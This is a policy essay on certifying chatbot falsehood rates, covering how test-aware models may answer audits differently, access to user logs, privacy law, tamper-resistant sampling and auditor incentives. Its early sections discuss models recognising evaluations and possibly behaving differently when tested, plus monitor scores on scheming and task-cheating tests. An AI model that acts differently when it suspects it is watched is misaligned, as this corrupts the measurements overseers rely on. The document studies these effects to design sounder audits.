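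The evidence from current models is only indirect. Anthropic reports that evaluation awareness has so far had "only modest behavioral effects" in Sonnet 5, but this assessment concerns alignment in general. Sonnet 5 mentions tests more than earlier models did, and it declined to answer 26.6% of the questions in AA-Omniscience, a factual test without web search. These two findings may be unrelated, since Anthropic had also observed high rates of evaluation awareness in some scenarios with Claude Mythos 5, which declined only 5.7% of the same questions.

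Williams and colleagues had a monitor estimate how much GPT-5.2's reasoning about oversight influenced its decisions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The scores averaged 50.5 on the scheming tests and 72.7 on tests of cheating on tasks, but 0.25 on AIME and 0.53 on OpenAI-Proof QA. This suggests that the model rarely adjusts its behaviour on ordinary exam questions because of oversight, at least in ways that show in its reasoning. It could still have a habit of answering exam-like questions in a different style, since that would need no reasoning.

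### If the model notices but answers the same way

A model that can identify a test but answers it exactly as it would answer a user gives an unbiased falsehood rate. On this view, detectability is harmless until someone shows that it changes the answers. The arithmetic supports the first part of the argument. Let t_audit be the share of audit queries that the model treats as tests, t_real the same share in real use, and d the change in the falsehood rate when it treats a query as a test. If the queries otherwise match and d is the same for all of them,

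measured − true = (t_audit − t_real) × d.

If treating a query as a test doesn't change the falsehood rate (d = 0), the bias is zero, however easily the model detects the audit. But if it lowers the rate by 2 percentage points, and GPT-5.2 treats the queries it labels as tests as such, an exam-style audit would understate the rate by about 1.9 points, giving 3.1% when the true rate is 5%. With replayed traffic, the bias would be less than 0.01 points.

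The problem with the objection is that a certifier doesn't know d. Its value may also differ between models, so a reassuring result for one release doesn't carry over to the next. Detection scores can't stand in for d, since Nayan and colleagues found only one significant correlation out of 15 between their measures of detection, behaviour and how easily researchers could steer a model. A highly detectable audit may therefore be accurate, but an error of 2 percentage points in a rate of 5% would be serious. If audit queries look like tests as often as real queries do, the certifier doesn't need to know d.

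The formula also shows why an auditor shouldn't try to remove every sign of a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes between test awareness caused by the task and test awareness caused by the test environment. A task that triggers test awareness in an audit will also trigger it in real use, so the audit should include that effect. The sample should therefore include homework questions and users' trick questions in the proportions found in real use.

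### Consequences for each source of queries

Replayed logs are the safest source on present evidence, provided that the auditor also reproduces the hidden instructions and tools. The GPT-5.2 results don't show whether removing identifying details helps a model recognize an audit, because OpenAI removed them from both the real and the replayed conversations. But GPT-5.2 labelled only 5.38% of the real conversations as tests, so removing those details can't have raised that rate by more than 5.38 percentage points.

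A cruder filter might be easier for the model to detect. A message asking how "PERSON-2" voted doesn't look like something a user would type, and the markers in half of ShareChat's conversations could have a similar effect. Realistic substitutes would hide the filter better, but scoring the original questions in a secure environment avoids the problem altogether.

In conversations from public corpora, another model wrote the earlier replies, and its style can affect how test-like the conversation seems. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote the replies in a real coding conversation explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like it seemed. All the judging models rated Claude Opus 4.5's conversations as the most like real use. Whether a conversation came from the judge's own model family made little difference.

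Resampling the final reply doesn't remove this effect. When Li and colleagues had the judging models rewrite up to the last nine messages of each conversation, the original writer still explained 8% to 11% of the variation. A certifier who tests Claude on conversations ChatGPT wrote may therefore use prefixes that look more like tests than Claude's own traffic does. Sampling only opening messages avoids the problem but leaves out long conversations.

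Synthetic queries are easier to recognize as audit queries, especially when a model invents the whole situation. Simulated users tend to write long, polite messages, which are an obvious cue. Anthropic's results suggest starting from real sessions where possible. When a certifier writes questions from a usage summary, there is no real wording to start from, so those questions need the same checks as other synthetic queries.

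Exam-style questions are the easiest to detect. A certifier can remove the answer-format instructions and put the question in a user's words, but rewriting alone may not be enough. Xiong and colleagues generated seven versions of each prompt and kept the one their detector rated most realistic. The share of prompts the detector classified as real use rose only from 14.8% to 26.4%.

Curated questions are well suited to measuring d directly because their answers are known. Suppose a certifier asks a model 2,000 factual questions, each in both exam wording and users' wording, with the same tools and the same freedom to say "I don't know". If the model answers 120 questions falsely only in users' wording and 80 only in exam wording, the exam format lowers the falsehood rate by 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points. The certifier should check that both versions of each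 question have the same correct answer.

The developer can also have the audited model label random samples of audit queries and real traffic as one or the other, in separate sessions so the labelling question can't influence its answers. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI advises readers to interpret an absence of observed alignment failures alongside its findings on evaluation awareness. A truthfulness certificate could similarly print the two labelling rates next to the falsehood rate.

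## What access certifiers get to real traffic

A certifier can measure a falsehood rate on real queries without receiving any logs. Even if it holds millions of conversations, it may not know what the developer left out. An audit's results can be wrong because the sampling frame is incomplete, the draw isn't random, the queries differ from what users wrote, or the judge makes mistakes. To check for more of these problems itself, a certifier usually has to see more of users' conversations.

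### Five levels of access

| Arrangement | What the certifier can check | What it takes on trust | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published aggregates | Whether its own test has the published mix of topics | The published figures | Almost none |
| Its questions, run by the developer | The wording of the questions, and whether the answers are consistent | Which conversations the developer used, and how | Low |
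| Its code, run on the developer's data | The draw, the filters and the calculation | That the data are genuine and complete | Low if only totals leave |
| Logs in a secure room | Also the wording of queries and the judge's verdicts | That the frame is complete | Outsiders read private messages |
| A copy of the logs | The same, repeatedly and with its own tools | That the frame is complete, and what de-identification removed | Highest, because nobody can undo a leak |

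A certifier can use published aggregates, such as OpenAI's Signals, to correct the mix of queries in its own test, but it can't tell whether the published mix is right.

In the second arrangement, the certifier decides what to ask, as the outside groups did in Anthropic's pilot. A certifier could ask what share of messages concern medicine doses, then ask again in different words or for a week the developer has already reported on. Inconsistent answers would reveal a mistake, but answers could also agree because they all came from the same incomplete set of conversations.

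In the third arrangement, the developer runs the audit inside its own systems and releases only the totals, as described earlier, but the certifier writes the program. Some processors can sign a record of which program they ran, so the certifier can check that the developer used the right one. But the record doesn't show whether the developer removed awkward conversations beforehand.

Totals can also reveal something about individuals. Suppose a program counts the users in a sample who mention cancer and returns 41. If the certifier runs it again without one particular account and gets 40, the certifier has learned that this user mentioned cancer. The developer should therefore approve each program in advance and refuse runs whose samples differ by only a few people.

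Reading logs in a secure room lets the certifier check whether a filter has spoiled the questions and whether the judge is accurate. The certifier doesn't have to read many. If the judge is wrong about 10% of answers, a random sample of 50 has a 99.5% chance of including at least one mistake. For a first check, reading 50 conversations seems much less intrusive than copying 50,000.

A copy of the data is most useful for later work, because the certifier can ask next year's model the same questions. For a single certificate, a certifier who can already run code on the data and read a small subsample gains little from having a copy.

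None of the five arrangements shows that the frame is complete. The certifier could check this by holding some conversations with the product through ordinary accounts, then looking for them in the developer's list. If the list leaves out 10% of conversations and the certifier has planted 30, there is a 96% chance that at least one of those 30 is missing. The certifier has to search the whole list, because a sample of 2,000 would almost never contain a planted conversation. The accounts used also have to resemble those the developer might exclude.

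Some traffic isn't in the developer's logs. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a system that stores each business customer's data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use certain models with zero data retention. To audit this traffic, a certifier would need each customer's agreement and might also need to run its program in each customer's cloud.

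### The 20 million ChatGPT logs

The largest known court order to give private chat logs to an outside party came from a copyright case. The New York Times and other news publishers sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that ChatGPT can reproduce their articles word for word. In May 2024, they asked for chat logs related to their content.

OpenAI (2025) explained in a court filing why it couldn't look up every conversation that mentioned the New York Times. It compresses old conversations and stores them offline, where only a little information about each one, such as its date, remains searchable. Finding every mention would mean decompressing billions of conversations, so the two sides agreed to search a sample instead.

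The publishers and OpenAI took months to agree on the size of the sample. In May 2025, the publishers proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million in June. The publishers asked the court for 120 million, then accepted 20 million while keeping the right to ask for more.

In August, the publishers gave OpenAI a list of nearly 20 million conversations they had picked from an index that OpenAI supplied. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes the sample as random and covering December 2022 to November 2024. Both accounts can be true if the publishers picked at random. The sample excluded the API and the Enterprise, Edu and Business versions of ChatGPT. It also included only logs OpenAI had retained, so conversations users had deleted were presumably missing.

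OpenAI then spent about two and a half months retrieving the conversations and removing identifying details. In October, it offered to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. The publishers estimated that these would number 200 to 1,200, or 0.001% to 0.006% of the total. They refused, partly because the search terms would reveal their lawyers' thinking, and asked the court for all 20 million.

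Magistrate judge Ona Wang agreed with them. In an *Order* of 7 November 2025, Wang found that OpenAI hadn't explained why de-identification and the case's protective order, which restricts what the parties may do with evidence, were not enough to protect users. Wang also cited a lawsuit by music publishers against Anthropic, in which a court had ordered the company to produce a sample of 5 million records.

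OpenAI objected that Anthropic had volunteered its whole sample, so the court in that case never had to weigh users' privacy against a demand for all of it. It also cited a 2021 case about the weight-loss app Noom, in which the judge required a search for relevant chats first. OpenAI argued that de-identification doesn't make a private conversation less private and can fail. After AOL published the search queries of 650,000 anonymised users in 2006, two reporters identified one of them.

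Wang declined to reconsider, and district judge Sidney Stein upheld both of Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider, a law blog, Stein found that three safeguards together protected users well enough: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the de-identification, and the protective order. He found no rule requiring a court to choose the least intrusive method. He also found that conversations unrelated to the publishers' articles were relevant, because they could bear on OpenAI's fair use defence.

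A falsehood rate depends on ordinary conversations because they make up most of the denominator. A certifier who received only conversations that matched a list of search terms could measure the rate only for those conversations.

The reason for refusing OpenAI's search offer also applies to audits. The blog points out that when one side controls the tools, the index and the matching rules, the other side can't check that the results are complete. The second arrangement in the table, in which the developer runs the certifier's questions, has this weakness.

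The case also shows that a developer can let outsiders pick conversations from an index and then retrieve and de-identify what they picked. An audit would need far fewer of them. Wang's order mentions Cochran's formula, which OpenAI had relied on in arguing about the size of the sample. To estimate a share p to within a margin e with 95% confidence, it requires

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e².

This is the source of the earlier figure of about 1,800 queries for a 5% falsehood rate. The publishers' sample of 20 million conversations is about 11,000 times as large because the conversations they were looking for are rare. A sample of 1,800 would probably contain none of them, but it would contain around 90 false answers. A certifier who asks for 2,000 conversations can therefore fairly argue that the publishers' sample is a poor guide to how much privacy users would lose in an audit.

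However, certifiers can't get logs in the same way. A court can compel a company that has been sued to produce evidence, but only if the evidence bears on the dispute. The protective order governs how the publishers may use the logs, so they aren't free to use them to publish a falsehood rate or write test questions. The process is also too slow for a certificate that needs renewing every three months. Twenty months passed between the first request and Stein's ruling, and by then the newest conversation in the sample was more than a year old.

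### What outside evaluators can see

Developers also give some outsiders access voluntarily. Until recently this mostly meant access to models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards, selected test results and, for some testers, the models' raw reasoning. For its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received similar access, along with answers to a questionnaire and a guide to setting up the software that surrounds OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Such a guide would help a certifier reproduce the conditions users get, but neither OpenAI's list nor METR's includes users' conversations.

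In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI went further and let evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Anthropic says it wants to be accountable to the public but can't publish everything relevant, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can see this material and report their conclusions.

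*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), an account in Ukrainian, describes the team as six people with company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. It also lists customer data among the few kinds of information that Anthropic can have removed from METR's reports. This suggests that the team might come across customer data, but doesn't show that it is allowed to look for users' chats.

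The first published result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI usage. Because the study was about research speed, "AI usage" presumably means use by Anthropic's staff.

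OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November that four organisations have separate assignments at the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work, starting in early December, on the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's terms for METR and for Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally.

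| Evaluator | Subject | Material named in the published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Attempts by models to subvert control | Selected models, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model, transcripts from training and testing, monitoring records |
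| Transluce | OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts from training and testing, safety documents |

The access described here and in Anthropic's announcement doesn't include users' conversations as such, though some evaluators may still see a few. OpenAI trains its models on conversations from people who permit it, and some of its tests replay production traffic, so the training data and test transcripts could include real messages. But a certifier couldn't calculate a falsehood rate from them, because OpenAI selected them for training or testing, not as a random sample of use.

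Transluce can ask for more access as it goes along. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. A certifier with the same terms could ask for a random sample of production traffic and, if refused, at least publish the refusal.

Many safety researchers consider OpenAI's programme too narrow. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce states that the access it has is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but regards it as a retreat from Altman's promise.

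OpenAI replies that it is sharing some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen to address the most important safety questions. It points out that no standards for such assessments exist yet and expects to deepen the arrangements. Its evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

Access to staff would also matter in a truthfulness audit. The engineers who maintain the logs know which conversations their software drops, and a certifier who can talk only to people the developer has approved may never hear about an undocumented filter.

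The harshest criticism is of Anthropic's arrangement with METR. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. This difference would matter more for a series of certificates than for a single measurement, because a developer could withdraw access just when its falsehood rate had risen.

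Apollo Research wants employee-like access for a different reason. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model miss dangers that arise earlier, while the company is still training it or using it internally. Users' chats are of little interest for that purpose, so the evaluators' terms are not evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic would refuse a certifier who asked for chats. The terms do show that both companies can give outsiders desks, devices and sensitive records, which is most of what a secure room requires.

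### What data protection law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a developer to share conversations with a certifier, but makes sharing a copy difficult. The developer needs a lawful basis, such as users' consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs users' own interests. It must also show that the new use is compatible with its original purpose for collecting the conversations. This is easier to show for scientific research and for statistics, such as a falsehood rate, if there are safeguards. The GDPR gives stricter protection to details about health, religion, politics or sex life, all of which people discuss with chatbots.

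De-identified conversations may fall outside these rules, depending on who holds them. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data with the names replaced can be personal data for the organisation that can restore the names, but not for a recipient with no realistic way of identifying anyone. This helps certifiers only if the text itself doesn't reveal who wrote it. Long texts often do reveal this, as shown by the attempts to identify scientists from anonymised interviews.

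The GDPR also requires organisations to use no more personal data than they need for their purpose. If a certifier needs only totals to issue a certificate, giving it a full copy of the data is hard to justify. This favours running the certifier's code on the developer's data instead.

An independent certifier probably needs its own lawful basis for using the data, even if the developer hires it as a "processor", a contractor that handles data on the developer's behalf. A processor has to follow the developer's instructions about the data, but an independent certifier has to make its own decisions about the sample. A certifier that makes those decisions is probably responsible for the data in its own right.

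The US has no general federal privacy law, so state laws and the developer's privacy policy set most of the limits on sharing user traffic. A developer that wanted to give certifiers access could therefore start by telling its users.

### What regulators and researchers can demand

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and other information from a developer. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an API or other technical means, including the source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

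These powers are much stronger than a private certifier's, but they mainly concern the model itself. The Commission may ask for information it needs to check compliance, which could conceivably include figures on how people use a model. However, the Act does not limit how often a chatbot may be wrong, so a request for logs to measure a falsehood rate would need some other justification, such as a systemic risk.

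The Act classes some systems as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Once its duties for these systems apply, providers will have to give authorities the systems' automatically generated logs on a reasoned request. An ordinary chatbot isn't normally in this class, and the logs go to the authority, not to a certifier.

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to giving outsiders a right of access. It lets researchers vetted by a national regulator demand non-public data from very large online platforms and search engines, which are those that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and have been designated by the Commission. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, study systemic risks such as harm to public health or elections, and publish their results free of charge. The service can object that the data would expose trade secrets or create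 a security problem.

This right may cover a chatbot that searches the web, since it may count as a search engine. A chatbot that only generates text fits neither that definition nor the definition of a platform, which spreads its users' content to the public. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU for the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold. If a designation covered only search, researchers could request the questions for which ChatGPT searched the web, but perhaps not those it answered without searching.

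Even then, a certifier might not qualify. A company that sells certificates isn't independent of commercial interests, and a truthfulness audit counts as research on systemic risk only if it concerns something like medical or election falsehoods. A university group could do such an audit and publish a rate for those subjects.

The same Act requires designated services to pay for an independent audit at least once a year and to give the auditors all relevant data. The form of this arrangement is much closer to what a truthfulness certifier needs. But the auditors check whether the service meets its duties under the Act, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks, and none of those duties specifies a falsehood rate.

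## Who draws the sample

Even when a certifier has access to real traffic, the developer's staff may choose which queries go into the sample, and they can change the measured falsehood rate through that choice without falsifying any log entries.

### Six choices that can lower the rate

| Choice | An ordinary reason for it | How it can lower the falsehood rate |
|---|---|---|
| Date window | Avoiding a week with an outage | The window also misses an election or tax deadline |
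| Eligibility rules | The replay software can't open attached files | The sample loses the model's errors about files |
| Privacy filter | Protecting people named in the logs | Questions about little-known people become unanswerable |
| Definition of a factual query | Counting every message is simpler | Greetings and poems dilute the errors |
| Redraws | The first sample seemed to contain a fault | Staff look for faults mainly after a bad result |
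| Advance knowledge of the items | Engineers need to test the software | Engineers can correct the model's answers to those items |

Suppose a certificate requires a falsehood rate of at most 3%. Questions about attached files make up 5% of queries, and the model answers 30% of them falsely, compared with 2% of all other queries. The true rate is 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 2% = 3.4%, so the model should fail. If the eligibility rules exclude questions about files, the measured rate is 2% and the model passes, even though the judge made no mistakes and the developer had a legitimate technical reason for the rule.

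The developer could bring the rate down to 3.0% by removing just 1.5% of all queries, which is less than a third of those about files. A limit on file size could do that.

Redrawing the sample can have the same effect, even if no queries are excluded. In a random sample of 2,000 queries, a model with a true false-answer rate of 3.4% has an 18% chance of giving 60 or fewer false answers and passing. If the developer draws five samples and reports the best, the chance of passing rises to 63%.

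Advance knowledge of the queries is harder to detect afterwards. The model in the example would give about 68 false answers to 2,000 queries. If engineers saw the queries first and corrected a quarter of those answers, the measured rate of false answers would fall to about 2.6%, but users would see almost no benefit. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a US standards institute programme that avoids this problem by using blind datasets.

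### A draw that the developer can't steer

The certifier can control the selection while the logs stay with the developer. One way to do this has six steps:

1. The certifier fixes the rules in writing, including the period, the messages that count, the privacy filter, the sample size, the judge's instructions and the limit for passing.
2. The developer lists every log entry from the period, including those that the rules will exclude, and publishes a cryptographic commitment to the list.
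3. A public event that nobody can predict or control, such as the next draw of a named national lottery, then supplies a random seed.
4. The certifier's code runs inside the developer's systems. It uses the seed to pick entries from the list, and only then applies the eligibility rules.
5. The code records every entry that it picked and then excluded, with the reason.
6. The certifier compares the length of the list with usage counts from independent sources.

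The commitment relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, and nobody can feasibly find a second text that gives it too. The developer hashes each entry, then hashes the results together in pairs until a single string remains, and publishes that string. The developer can later prove that a particular entry was in a list of a billion by revealing about 30 hashes. The developer also adds a secret random value to each entry before hashing it, so that outsiders can't guess a short message and confirm the guess by hashing it themselves.

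The developer should commit to the audited model and its settings in the same way. Otherwise, it could still swap the model after learning which queries the seed had picked.

| Step | What it prevents | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Rules fixed in advance | Choosing the rules after seeing the results | Rules that favour the model from the start |
| Commitment | Changing the list after the deadline | Omissions and invented entries before the deadline |
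| Public seed | Redraws, hand-picking and advance knowledge of the items | Abandoning the audit and starting another |
| Certifier's code | Hidden filters in the draw | False or incomplete data |
| Exclusion log | Unreported exclusions from the list | Exclusions made before the list existed |
| Independent counts | Large omissions or many invented entries | Omissions smaller than the counts' own error |

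Applying the eligibility rules after the draw makes their effect visible. In the example, the code would pick 2,000 entries and exclude about 100 because they involve files. If the developer can score those 100 by other means, it will find about 30 false answers, compared with 38 among the other 1,900. The total of 68 false answers in 2,000 gives the true rate of 3.4%. If nobody can score the excluded entries, the certificate can at least state that the audit left out 5% of use, so the overall rate is between 1.9% and 6.9%.

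Even if the rules are fixed early, the certifier should write them, because the developer may know from internal tests which subjects its model gets wrong. The certifier should also use the seed to pick the weeks. If the audit measures the replies users received, a developer that knew the weeks in advance could let the model reason for longer during them.

The certifier can prevent abandoned audits by registering each audit publicly before the commitment and publishing the outcome whatever happens. The register should cover all certifiers, because a developer that hired three of them to audit the model in the example, each with a separate sample of 2,000, would have about a 45% chance of passing at least once.

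### Entries missing from the list

The most serious gap in this protocol is that the developer can leave entries out before it commits to the list. If it leaves out the conversations about files, the draw will be random, the exclusion log will be empty, and the audit will report 2.0%.

Independent counts can reveal a large omission. Possible sources include invoices from the cloud companies that run the model and estimates from firms that measure app and website traffic. But counts accurate only to within 3% can't reveal the 1.5% omission that was enough for a pass. They are more useful for detecting invented entries, because the developer would have to add 13% more entries, all without falsehoods, to lower the rate from 3.4% to 3.0%.

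The certifier can detect smaller gaps by planting its own conversations. After the commitment, the certifier names them and asks the developer to prove that each one is in the list, so nobody has to search the whole list. If the developer had dropped 1.5% of entries at random, about 200 planted conversations would give a 95% chance of detecting the omission. Omissions that follow a rule are easier to find, because a few planted conversations of each kind, with and without files, in several languages and on several types of account, would reveal any rule that removes a whole kind.

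The developer could also commit to each day's entries at the end of that day. It would then have to decide what to omit before anyone knew which weeks the audit would cover. Daily commitments would not expose a standing rule that drops all files, so the planted conversations remain necessary.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies and consider the top two not yet feasible. Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. A certificate based on this protocol should therefore state that the sample is random within the developer's list, and separately describe the evidence that the list is complete.

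### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The protocol also depends on a certifier willing to report a bad result. The best evidence on how auditors' incentives affect their findings comes from pollution control. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where a court had required yearly audits of highly polluting plants.

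Normally, each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, which was less than the estimated cost of taking and analysing the samples. For about half the plants, chosen at random, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- They had engineering colleges repeat 20% of the readings without warning.
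- In the second year, they paid the more accurate half of auditors 52,500 rupees and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the normal system, auditors reported that 73% of plants had particle levels in their smoke between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. Repeat readings showed only 19% of plants in that range. They also showed that 59% of plants exceeded the limit, whereas the auditors had reported 7%. Across all pollutants, about 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed a plant as within the limit.

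The reforms reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants in the reformed system, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring more honest auditors. The plants also cut their pollution, and most of the reductions came from the dirtiest ones.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also caution that the effects might weaken after two years, for instance if the people repeating the readings began to collude with auditors.

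The reforms did not fix selection. About 30% of plants filed no audit in a given year under either system, and these seemed to include especially dirty plants under the normal system. Auditors still arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could make sure its filters were running that day. Language model audits have similar problems when log entries are missing or the items are known in advance, and better incentives for the certifier wouldn't solve those either.

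The 80% figure doesn't carry over to AI. Gujarat's auditors were apparently inventing readings, and its regulator could close a plant, whereas a truthfulness certificate is voluntary. AI also has few evaluators, each with a reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can improve audits in concentrated markets, but point out that it has not been enough in US finance. Their most relevant finding is that the same audit firms reported differently depending on who hired, paid and checked them.

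A certification scheme could copy all four changes. For the repeat readings, a second body could rejudge a random 400 of the 2,000 answers. If the certifier had overlooked half of the 68 false answers, the second body would expect to find about seven of the overlooked ones.

### Picking the best of several results

Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by its visitors' votes, is an example of how selective reporting can affect AI evaluation. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4.

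To measure the advantage, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a small model under different names. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena, as the site is now called, replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. This is true, but the same noise makes picking the best score misleading. If 27 identical models took the same test, the highest score would on average be about one margin of error above their true level, or roughly 20 points with this experiment's margins. Arena puts the advantage at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and expects it to fade as new votes arrive. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since Singh and most of the other researchers worked at Cohere,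 which competes on the leaderboard.

The same thing would happen in a truthfulness audit. Suppose a developer has 27 versions of a model that all give untruthful answers at the same rate, 3.4%, and tests each on a separate sample of 2,000 queries. The best-scoring version would show a rate of about 2.6%. The remedy is to choose the version with one sample and certify it with a new sample.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* now requires something similar. Companies may still test several versions privately, but the site marks the released model's score as preliminary until that model has enough new votes. Nobody can stop the test of a public model once it begins. Singh and colleagues wanted a stricter rule that would make every private score public.

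For models that users can try on Arena shortly before release, the company must also confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Llama 4 showed the need for such a rule. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model it submitted had been customised to appeal to human voters.

### The terms evaluators accept now

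Evaluators of AI models already work under contracts that affect what they can publish. METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team before publishing its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood that the team would check only for confidential information, and it made no changes to its conclusions as a result of the review. But it acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

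A falsehood rate measured on private logs is based entirely on non-public information. Under similar terms, a developer could block publication of any rate it didn't like.

The terms of OpenAI's newer embedded programme are better in some respects. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo Research as saying that OpenAI can request the removal of confidential material, but can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer told a certifier about an undocumented filter, this rule could keep the filter out of the report, though the certifier could still disclose that the developer had refused to confirm something.

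Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. However, a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full findings, and Transluce can bring it disputes about access or redactions.

Evaluators can also publish an account of what the developer removed. Sato, of METR, listed the redactions from METR's GPT-5 evaluation, including some longer extracts of the model's reasoning. When Anthropic redacted its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the full version and publicly assessed the scope of the redactions and the reasons for them.

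The contract for a truthfulness certificate should let the developer correct factual errors and remove personal data or trade secrets before a fixed publication date. It should not let the developer remove the falsehood rate, the sample size, the list of exclusions or the fact that an audit took place.

Payment is harder to settle. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common fund for assessments, starting with money from members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Like Gujarat's central pool, this would make an evaluator less dependent on any one company, but the evaluator would still depend on the industry as a whole. Someone other than the companies should therefore assign the certifiers.

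Besides fees, acquisition offers and job moves can create conflicts of interest. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four embedded evaluators, for over $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose all financial relationships and that people observe a cooling-off period before moving between auditors and AI companies. Otherwise, an auditor might go easy on a future employer or assess systems they recently helped build. If certificates last three months, a one-year cooling-off period would keep an auditor's new recruit away from a former employer's next four certificates.

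Some of Brundage's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain from more demand for audits but would also have to follow these rules. Regulators are also considering independence requirements. In June, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) asked experts which ones should apply to outside evaluators of the riskiest general-purpose models.

### Objections from developers

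The protocol can keep conversations private, although developers may object that it exposes them. The commitment reveals no text, and the certifier's code can run without anyone reading the logs. If a user deletes a conversation, the developer can delete both the text and its random value, and the remaining hash will reveal nothing about the message.

The exclusion log poses a more difficult privacy problem. Some entries are ineligible because their users refused further use of their data. The code should record only how many of these entries there are and why they were excluded. The certificate will then have a gap, but readers will know it is there.

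Running an outsider's code on production logs is also a security risk. The developer can approve the code in advance and run it on a machine with no network connection. Judging answers may require web search, but the developer can do the judging in a separate step. The length of the list could reveal commercially sensitive figures about the product's growth, so the developer might share the length only with the certifier. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and security testers under controlled terms.

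Developers have a stronger argument when they say that outsiders don't understand the logs. One message may appear three times because the software retried it, and a field called "user" may include the company's own automated tests. A certifier that misread such entries could publish a precise but meaningless rate. The developer's engineers should therefore explain the logs, and the certifier should test its code on logs from an earlier week before finalizing the rules.

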